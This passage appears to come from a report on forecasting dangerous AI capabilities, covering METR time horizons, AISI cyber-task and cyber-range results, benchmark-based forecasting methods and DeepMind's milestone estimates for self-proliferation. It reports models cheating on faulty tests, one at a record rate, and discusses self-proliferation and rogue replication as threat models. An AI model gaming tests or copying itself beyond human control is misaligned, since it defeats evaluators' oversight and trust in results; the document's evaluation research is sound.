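Finally, METR estimated the longest horizon its suite could measure. A hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The projected worst case lay between the two. If OpenAI had built a model with that horizon by April, METR might not have been able to confirm it with the November suite.

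### What OpenAI's next models scored

OpenAI released four more models by the end of April 2026, and METR published horizons for three of them. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, after the projection period had ended. All rows except the first use the expanded suite.

| OpenAI model | Released | 50% horizon, cheating counts as failure | 50% horizon, cheating counts as success |
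|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 48 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 h | not available |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6.5 h | not available |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h | 13 h |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | none published by May 2026 | none published by May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 h | over 270 h |

Under METR's usual scoring, every OpenAI model it measured within the six months had a horizon of about half the projected worst case or less. Horizons hardly changed between December and March. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex predate METR's March correction, which lowered recent scores, so the apparent decline to GPT-5.4 may not be real.

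The change of suite makes the comparison more favourable to METR. When METR measured two OpenAI models on both suites, the horizon of o3 rose by 29% and that of GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the worst case by the same proportions turns 13 hours 25 minutes into between 17 and 21 hours. *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2026) reports that the upper end of the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 was 17 hours 30 minutes, which barely reaches the adjusted range. But the expanded suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not have shown with confidence that a model had exceeded the adjusted worst case.

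The projection therefore held for the models METR measured, but this is weak evidence that the method works. A limit that only 2.5% of projections exceed should hold almost every time, and a much cruder method could also have produced a limit that three models stayed under.

METR's public chart is also missing GPT-5.5. In May, METR listed it among the recent models without a horizon and warned that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. GPT-5.5 was the last OpenAI model released before the end of April and had higher benchmark scores than its predecessors, so it was the most likely to come near the limit. The projection was also meant to cover models that OpenAI had developed but not released, and the chart contains none of those.

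How METR treats cheating now matters more than any of these adjustments. Counting cheating as success multiplied the horizon by 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and by 2.3 for GPT-5.4, if the latter's 13-hour figure is right. That figure comes from an AI-generated news article credited to Smith, and would put the model very close to METR's unadjusted worst case. For GPT-5.6 Sol the factor was about 24, based on figures in eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

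Neither way of scoring gives the horizon an evaluator wants. A model that exploits a faulty test hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its skill. But counting it as a failure understates the model's skill if it would have done the work honestly without the shortcut. Cheating that reviewers miss also inflates the score. METR could ignore the problem in November 2025, when it did not affect the conclusion. By June 2026, whether the result fell within the range the suite can measure depended on the scoring method.

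Other developers' models came closer to the limit. In February 2026, METR first put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*), above the limit of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a corrected figure of about 12 hours, which is below it. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April with at least 16 hours. These results don't contradict a projection about OpenAI, but anyone who read it as a limit for the whole industry would have been wrong based on the original figure and unable to tell based on the corrected one.

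### AISI's growth curve for cyber skills

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the same approach to a narrower skill. It tests models on self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. Human experts completed over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI calculates an 80% horizon for each model, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

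All these results depend on a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones and still calculate a horizon for the newest, but the capped results understate what models can do. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so the capped results may also understate the growth between generations.

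In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models appeared that were trained to reason at length before answering. Horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the older estimate and 5.9-fold at the newer one.

AISI tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time and refitting the curve. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend. But this range is a poor guide to how wrong the estimate might be, because every fit used the same tasks, human times and token cap, and nearly the same models. AISI's estimate from three months earlier was far outside the range.

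The next two models that AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon from September 2025 had grown at the February rate, it would have reached roughly 45 minutes by April 2026. The actual prediction could be higher, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the fitted curve. But Mythos Preview passed all six of the suite's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

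AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model of past results, not as a prediction, but anyone who had used it for planning would have underestimated agents' capability within months. AISI says it can't yet tell whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The suite can't show how large the jump was either. A model that can solve 80% of all cyber tasks of this length and fails the rest would still have a 26% chance of solving all six in the suite. AISI has human times from only a few attempts at these six tasks, and the longest takes 12 hours, so the results don't show where the two models' reliability starts to fall. The estimates for both models have very wide error bars at the upper end.

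AISI found some support for its growth rate in METR's data. It calculated that METR's 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The agreement makes it less likely that either rate is a quirk of one task suite. It isn't evidence about real attacks, because METR's tasks, like AISI's, are self-contained and have no one working against the model.

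### From isolated tasks to whole networks

In a real intrusion, an attacker must find a way through many machines, and an early mistake can spoil later steps. AISI uses its cyber ranges to test whether models that solve isolated tasks can also carry out such an intrusion. When it published its cyber horizons in May 2026, it had two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. It does not calculate horizons from them because there are too few.

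AISI had meanwhile received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 3 of 10 | not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not solved |

Success on isolated tasks carried over to the ranges, but at a lower rate. GPT-5.5 almost never failed the long isolated tasks, yet it finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts, even with a much larger token budget. An evaluator who had seen only the isolated tasks would have known the model was strong, but would probably have overestimated its chances on the range.

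Part of the reason is that small failure rates compound over a long chain. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones were an independent trial, a model that passed 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of its runs, and one that passed 98.4% would finish 60%. This calculation shows how the completion rate can double when performance on single tasks has barely changed, and why a suite that models have nearly saturated gives so little warning of such a rise. It does not estimate the models' actual reliability, because real steps are not independent and agents can try again after a mistake.

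Ten attempts are also very few. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a rate from 26% to 88%, so chance alone could explain the difference between the two checkpoints on The Last Ones. The three completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, since no model had solved that range before. As AISI points out, capability can jump without a new model release, so an estimate made for one checkpoint may be out of date before the public version appears.

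Cooling Tower, like The Last Ones, has no defenders and gives the model its first foothold, though AISI plans to add active defences. On a live network, a security team could notice the model's first noisy command and cut it off, so its skill at the remaining steps would not matter. Or the model could finish before the team responded. The growth curve does not show which is more likely, because none of the results behind it come from a network with defenders.

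AISI later built a hardened range, Zero Energy, but it did not fill this gap. In 2026, however, AI agents reached real systems outside their tests, which gave evaluators some unplanned observations of how agents behave there.

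## Predicting agent performance from general benchmark scores

To make their projections, METR and AISI had to find out how long each of their tasks takes a person, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper approach uses scores on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems in fields such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Developers and outside groups already publish these scores for almost every new AI model. If the scores rise with success on harder tasks, evaluators can use them to predict how a model will do on a task it has never attempted, or how next year's models will do.

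### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI predicted how well it would write code. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the company trained much smaller models in the same way, using at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It tested them on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and fitted this curve:

−mean(ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

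Here C is the training compute, α and k are fitted constants, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 (a typical pass rate of 2%) for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute, and 2 (a typical pass rate of 14%) for one with a thousandth. Each thousandfold increase in compute then halves the left-hand side, so the curve predicts a value of 1 for GPT-4, or a typical pass rate of 37%.

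OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the result. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The prediction it published in detail, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Pass rates close to zero are difficult or impossible to estimate, so the method needs problems that every smaller model solves at least once in many attempts. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are usually most interested in tasks that current models never complete, which this rule excludes.

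Some results also reversed earlier trends. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### From many benchmarks to a few components

OpenAI could use compute as its yardstick because it had trained all the models the same way. Across developers, compute is a poor guide, since some get far more ability out of the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with benchmark scores, which let them use public models from many developers without training any themselves. Their method has four steps:

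1. Collect the scores of many models on a set of simple benchmarks. They used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks.
2. Reduce each model's scores to three numbers by principal component analysis.
3. Fit an S-curve from these three numbers to the success rate on a harder task, using only the weaker models.
4. Check the curve's predictions against the stronger models.

For the second step, imagine each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. A model's position along a component is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. The S-curve in the third step then has the form

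P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's positions on the three components and the other terms are fitted.

The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general capability because it is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second mainly reflects mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

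One component can account for this much because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. If eight standardised scores all had the same correlation r with one another, the first component would account for (1 + 7r)/8 of the variation, so a correlation of 0.77 would give 80%. Scale is a likely common cause, since the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each model family.

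How much of the variation in scores the first component accounts for also depends on which models are sampled. The sample ran from very small models to some of the largest open ones, so differences in overall strength were much larger than differences in specialisation. The first component would probably account for less of the variation among only the leading models, which are similar in overall strength.

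Ruan and colleagues tested whether the method extends to agents, using two collections of agent tasks. They held out the top tenth of models on each, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other. Curves fitted to much weaker models accurately predicted the held-out models' scores, and programming ability contributed heavily to the predictions. The result is encouraging but covers only two held-out models.

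### Abrupt gains

All these methods assume that performance improves smoothly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, where small models do no better than chance at a task and larger ones suddenly succeed. If dangerous skills appear this way, results from weaker models may not predict them.

Some of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an addition problem has a five-digit answer and a model's errors on each digit are independent. If the model gets each digit right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77% of the time.

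Other jumps appear because researchers tested too few models. With five models spread over a wide range of sizes, even a smooth S-curve can look like a step. Ruan and colleagues retested four tasks from Wei's list, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, with far more models. The results followed smooth curves, and curves fitted to weak models often predicted where performance would start rising sharply. The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024 and found in September that they accurately predicted the results of 20 newer models. But these predictions still needed some models that scored slightly above chance.

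But finer scoring doesn't make every task predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies multiple-choice tests. A language model gives every possible continuation of a text a probability, and evaluators score its answer by comparing the probability of the correct option with those of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 5% and the best wrong option 4%, and a larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability but gets the question wrong, because the probability of the wrong option grew even more.

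Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters across five model families and 12 benchmarks. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they counted only the probability assigned to the listed options, and fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. Using the Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit, helped little. To predict the result, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change.

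Partial credit is not a sufficient measure of dangerous capabilities, because the harm is often all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps may gain nothing. Measuring the steps separately can give earlier warning, but the number of successful attacks would still jump.

### Six ways to forecast the best available model

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the benchmark score of the best model available at a given time. Each method used either training compute or release date as its input. One-step methods fit an S-curve directly from that input to the benchmark score. Two-step methods first fit a straight line from the input to an intermediate measure of general ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score. The intermediate measure was either the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users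 compare answers from two AI models and choose the one they prefer. The more often a model wins, especially against strong opponents, the higher its rating.

They backtested the routes on 38 models and six benchmarks with an *expanding window*. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each route to all the earlier groups. The errors below are root mean square errors for the leading models, so 0.10 is roughly a miss of 10 percentage points.

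| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date did best when combined with an intermediate measure, although it was the worst single predictor of a benchmark score in a separate test on all models, not just the leading ones. Weak models come out all the time, so the date is a poor guide to any one model's ability, but the best available ability rises fairly steadily.

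Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings for their forecasts, although that method came second. Almost every leading model has a public Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 may also be noise, given how few leading models there were.

The backtest was easier than the forecast itself. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, whereas the forecasts were for about a year ahead. None of its six benchmarks required a model to act as an agent, so the results couldn't show that the same method works for agents.

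### The forecasts and what happened

Pimpale and colleagues applied the method to three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real Python projects. Cybench has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are puzzles from hacking competitions. RE-Bench measures machine-learning research skills on a scale where the starting code scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

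They made two forecasts for each of the first two benchmarks. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models with one simple scaffold. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. For RE-Bench, they had only the scores that METR had obtained for eight models with little elicitation.

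The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with later results. The best scores come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and the simple-agent score comes from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*.

| Benchmark | Forecast, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Result with a simple agent | Best result by end of 2025 |
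|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | no clear match | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | none | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was 6 points too high and the low one 24 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a 33-point gap between simple and highly tuned agents, but the gap was about 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model at the end of 2025. The simple agent in the table, mini-SWE-agent, isn't the scaffold they used, but that difference can hardly explain such a large error. Reasoning models are a more likely cause. They work through a problem at length before answering, so they need less help from the software around them. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves mostly to older kinds of models and warned that reasoning could make their forecasts too low.

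Agent software still affects scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 4 points higher with OpenAI's own agent software than with a bare terminal, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 15 points higher. Because the gain varies by model, evaluators can't correct for weak elicitation by adding a fixed amount to every score.

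The high forecast looks better on timing. In it, Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. The low forecast put 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% with mini-SWE-agent by September 2026, 16 months earlier.

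The reliability of these scores is doubtful. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59% of them (about 82) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. If models could not pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, close to the best result at the end of 2025. Before the audit, Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down, partly because the many models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems. Faulty tests may partly explain why the forecast was too high. They also make the later scores above 90% suspect, since a model may have passed such tests by remembering the expected fix.

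The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, and the true miss may be larger. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports first-attempt success rates on 35 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 100%. If the 100% figure is right, Opus 4.6 needed to solve only one of the five missing tasks to reach 90% of the full set. Pimpale and colleagues had expected 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April, so the forecast probably missed its own interval. This is uncertain because AI World describes the 100% as the share of tasks that Opus 4.6 solved within 30 attempts, which is much easier.

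The low Cybench forecast is harder to judge. TakeoverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 55%, exactly as forecast, but doesn't state which agent software produced the score.

Pimpale and colleagues suspected that few people had tried hard to get good results on Cybench, so even the high forecast started from scores that understated what models could do. Human forecasters also underestimated Cybench scores. In a survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62% on Cybench and 88% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found that some respondents had expected developers not to publish high cyber scores. On RE-Bench, the survey's median forecast of 1.1 was nearly exact, while the statistical forecast was far too low. This comparison is loose because the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks.

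All three forecasts used the same predicted Elo rating for general ability, so an error in that rating would have pushed them all in the same direction. The high forecasts missed in opposite directions, so a more accurate rating would not have fixed both. At least one of the S-curves used to convert ratings to scores must also have been wrong, or a benchmark had changed what it measured.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

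A single benchmark soon becomes too easy, which makes long trends hard to follow. To address this, Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025, which combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks (*Impact Report 2025*). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which fits the usual S-curve to average scores on whole benchmarks instead of results on single tasks. The fit estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. The slope depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other results connect them. If model A took benchmarks 1 and 2 and model B took 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 help place benchmarks 1 and 3 on the same scale.

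Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with fewer than four scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI's published index uses the same approach with different units.

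The combined scale gives a longer history to extrapolate from, but the method can still miss a change in how developers build models. A trend that Ho and colleagues fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues had deliberately chosen the date to make this a hard test of the method. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, and probably overestimated, because most models still score near zero on them.

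A single score also leaves out a model's particular strengths. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. An analysis of nearly the same data found a second component that the analyst called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

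Such differences can matter more than the average to an evaluator of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a test of one dangerous skill has difficulty 3 and slope 4. A model with an overall capability of 2.5 should pass 12% of it. If the developer has trained the model heavily in that field, and it performs there like a model with a capability of 2.9, it should pass 40%. The hidden difference of 0.4 is about nine months of progress at the average rate Ho and colleagues measured for leading models.

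Even versions of the same model can have different strengths. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that some versions saved during training did better on tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore used the highest score that any version achieved in each field, which averaging each version's scores across fields would have hidden.

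General scores can still help an evaluator decide which models to examine closely. To predict a particular dangerous skill from them, the evaluator also needs results on that skill from models that sometimes succeed. If every model fails the full task, all the results lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve and the evaluator can't tell where it starts to rise, so they have to look for success on parts of the task.

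## Estimating the chance of self-proliferation from separate milestones

Self-proliferation means that an AI agent obtains money and computing power, sets up copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. METR's rogue replication scenario depends on this ability. Google tested its first Gemini models for it, and *Gemini* (2023), its report on them, did not find agents built on Pro and Ultra to be close to succeeding on most of the tasks. This finding gives no probability of success, which is hard to estimate by repeating the full task if every attempt fails.

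In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate the probability that an AI agent completes a self-proliferation task. One is to split the task into milestones and test the agent on each separately. The other is to have an expert help the agent through the task and measure how much help it needs.

### What a run of failures rules out

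Even a record without a single success limits how high the success rate can be. Suppose an agent fails all n of its runs. An evaluator might start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before testing. After the n failures, the probability that the true rate is above p is

P(rate > p) = (1 − p)^(n+1)

If an agent fails all n runs of a task, the 97.5% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/(n+1)). The bound is about 28% after ten failures and 8.6% after 40. For large n it is roughly 3.7/n, so making it ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. To show that an agent succeeds less than once in 2,700 attempts, evaluators would need nearly 10,000 failed runs, and each run of a long task can take hours.

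### Milestones with prepared starting points

Phuong and colleagues divided each task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, they started the agent in a state where someone had already completed the earlier ones, using a solution written by a person. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the separate success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

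Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone once the first is done, and k is the number of milestones.

On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses this record and reports that DeepMind's bound for the whole task was below 1 in 2,700.

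Multiplying the four upper bounds of 28% would give 1 in 152, but that assumes all four rates are at their upper limits together. With independent uniform priors, the chance that all four are that high is about 1 in 2.6 million. Phuong and colleagues instead worked out the probability distribution of the product and took its 97.5th percentile. After ten failures, the average rate for one milestone is 1 in 12, so the average product is about 1 in 21,000.

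Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given an upper bound of 8.6%. The milestone method gives a bound about 230 times lower from forty shorter runs. This result depends on three assumptions.

Multiplying the milestone pass rates gives the chance of completing the whole task only if the milestones are independent. Suppose an agent finds a good plan in 5% of its runs, and passes all four milestones with the plan and none without it. It completes the task once in 20 attempts. When evaluators test it from prepared states, it passes each milestone 5% of the time, so multiplying the pass rates gives 1 in 160,000. It would also have a 13% chance of failing all 40 tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Bishop and Povyakalo on software components, which implies that testing the milestones separately gives no stronger a bound than testing the whole task if any kind of dependence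 is possible.

The prepared states also have to resemble those an agent would reach by itself. A person's solution may make the next milestone easier because it is cleaner than anything the agent would have produced, or harder because it is unfamiliar to the agent.

Finally, there must be no other way to complete the task, because the product covers only the prescribed route. This is plausible for one of DeepMind's tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address in that order. It is less plausible for the "Build product" task, where the agent was supposed to sign up for an online service before installing web software but could have done so afterwards.

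### Counting an expert's help

When the agent made no progress at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used a method called *expert best-of-N*. At each step the model writes N possible outputs, which evaluators sort from most to least probable according to the model. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one likely to make progress. Picking number i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, and the estimated success rate is

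P(task) ≈ the product, over all steps, of 1 / (i(i + 1))

Picking the first output counts as one bit and halves the estimate. Picking the third counts as about 3.6 bits and divides the estimate by 12. An agent therefore gets a very low estimate if experts have to search far down its list of outputs at many steps.

Even the easiest step counts as one bit, so it halves the estimate even if all N outputs would make progress and the agent needs no help. Ten such steps reduce the estimate to 1 in 1,024. Adding trivial steps to an easy task can therefore raise its bit count to that of a hard task while hardly changing its real success rate. No other formula for converting bits into a probability could fix this, because it would give both tasks the same estimate despite their very different success rates.

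### Checking both methods against measured success rates

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the two methods on tasks that agents can complete often enough for their success rate to be measured directly. The ten tasks involved running Python code, using a terminal, and solving logic and maths problems, and each had two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. For every task, they ran 100 full attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone. For the expert method, they did three runs per task, with 16 outputs at each step.

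Later milestones started from states that the model itself had reached in earlier successful runs. Each full attempt received two scores. Strict scoring counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, while outcome scoring required only a correct final answer.

The milestone estimates were good with strict scoring, and the measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. With outcome scoring, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and all ten estimates were too low. The table shows five of the tasks, with the full attempts scored by outcome.

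| Task | Success in full attempts | Milestone estimate | Milestone upper limit | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and rerun a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 25% | 33% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Amounts of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

A few of the seven misses were narrow enough to be chance, since 100 attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The scavenger hunt and freon results are too far off to be chance. The agents were finding correct answers by routes that the milestones left out. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a longer account of the same work, gives examples. One model solved a problem in marathons per hour when the researchers had expected kilometres per hour. Models also sometimes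 guessed the output of a long program without running it.

The expert estimates were too low on every task and bore little relation to the actual success rates. For example, the repeated doubling task has eight easy steps, and the agent almost always completed it. The method estimated a success rate of only 0.4%, because eight bits of help translate to a 1 in 256 chance.

Both methods reduce variance, meaning that estimates differ less when the experiment is repeated. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so the full rate is 1 in 400. In 100 full attempts, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second, and there is a 78% chance that none succeed. Testing each milestone 100 times takes about the same effort and, in the researchers' simulation, reduced the variance by a factor of 9.5. However, the estimates are still biased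 towards making an agent look safer than it is.

The script-editing task is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities because success was rare. The estimate was 30 times too low, and even its upper limit was ten times too low. The estimate also depended heavily on where tests of the second milestone started. Only seven of 100 runs had passed the first milestone, with poor solutions, so every test of the second started from one of those seven. When the researchers used a human-written solution as the starting point instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. If no agent could complete a dangerous task, evaluators couldn't tell which estimate was closer to the truth.

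The researchers also proposed a replacement for expert best-of-N, in which the expert counts how many of the outputs at each step would make progress. If 3 of 10 would, the estimated success rate for that step is 30%. On most tasks this came much closer to the agents' actual success rate, but it gave an estimate of 24% for the freon task, where agents got the right answer in 91% of attempts. The method treats outputs that wouldn't make progress as certain failures, even though an agent may notice a mistake and recover.

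### From a single trial to a campaign of attempts

DeepMind's bound covers one pass through the task. An agent outside testing could keep trying, and its chance of eventually succeeding depends on how much it loses each time it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues studied how much evidence a claim about an agent that keeps trying requires. They call a test record with no successes a *clean sheet*, and count each try at a milestone as one attempt.

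If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Within B attempts, there are B − k + 1 places where such a streak can end, so

P(completing the task) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where p₁ to pₖ are the success rates at the milestones. If the agent keeps all its progress, any k of the B attempts can be the successful ones. The factor in front is then the number of ways to choose k items from B, which is far larger.

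Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 1% of the time and makes 100 attempts. Its chance of passing all four is about one in a million if every failure erases its progress, and 1.8% if it keeps its progress.

Their main result gives the smallest clean sheet that can support a claim when the risk limit is very low. Some tasks have checkpoints, which divide them into segments, and a failure then erases only the progress made within the current segment. The number of failed tests needed is approximately

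ln(1/α) × (Bᵃ / (a! × ε))^(1/K)

where ε is the highest acceptable chance of completing the task and α is the accepted chance of wrongly approving an agent that exceeds it. The formula counts only segments that the agent would rarely complete within B attempts. There are a such segments, with K milestones between them. Evaluators should divide nearly all their tests equally among those K milestones.

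With four milestones (K = 4), a = 1 if the agent loses all its progress, so 10,000 times as many attempts require only ten times as many failed tests. If the agent keeps all its progress, a = 4 and the number of failed tests required grows in proportion to the attempts. To be 97.5% confident that the risk over a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed tests if the agent loses all its progress and 16 million if it keeps it.

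They then applied their method to DeepMind's record of ten failures at each of four milestones. The table shows how many attempts that record covers if the chance of completing the task must stay below 1%, again with 97.5% confidence. The last column shows the effect of doubling the number of tests.

| What a failure erases | Attempts covered, 10 failures per milestone | Attempts covered, 20 failures per milestone |
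|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169 | 2,427 |
| Nothing | 10 | 19 |

The figure of 169 attempts comes from the highest success rate, equal across milestones, at which 40 failures would still have a 2.5% chance of happening. At that rate, 8.8%, the chance of four successes in a row is 1 in 16,600. Such a streak can end at 166 places in 169 attempts, and the chances at those places add up to just under 1%. A computer-assisted proof raises the figure to 185. DeepMind's 1 in 2,700 is a Bayesian estimate that starts from uniform priors, while the newer method limits how often evaluators would approve an unsafe agent, so 1 in 16,600 is not a correction of DeepMind's number.

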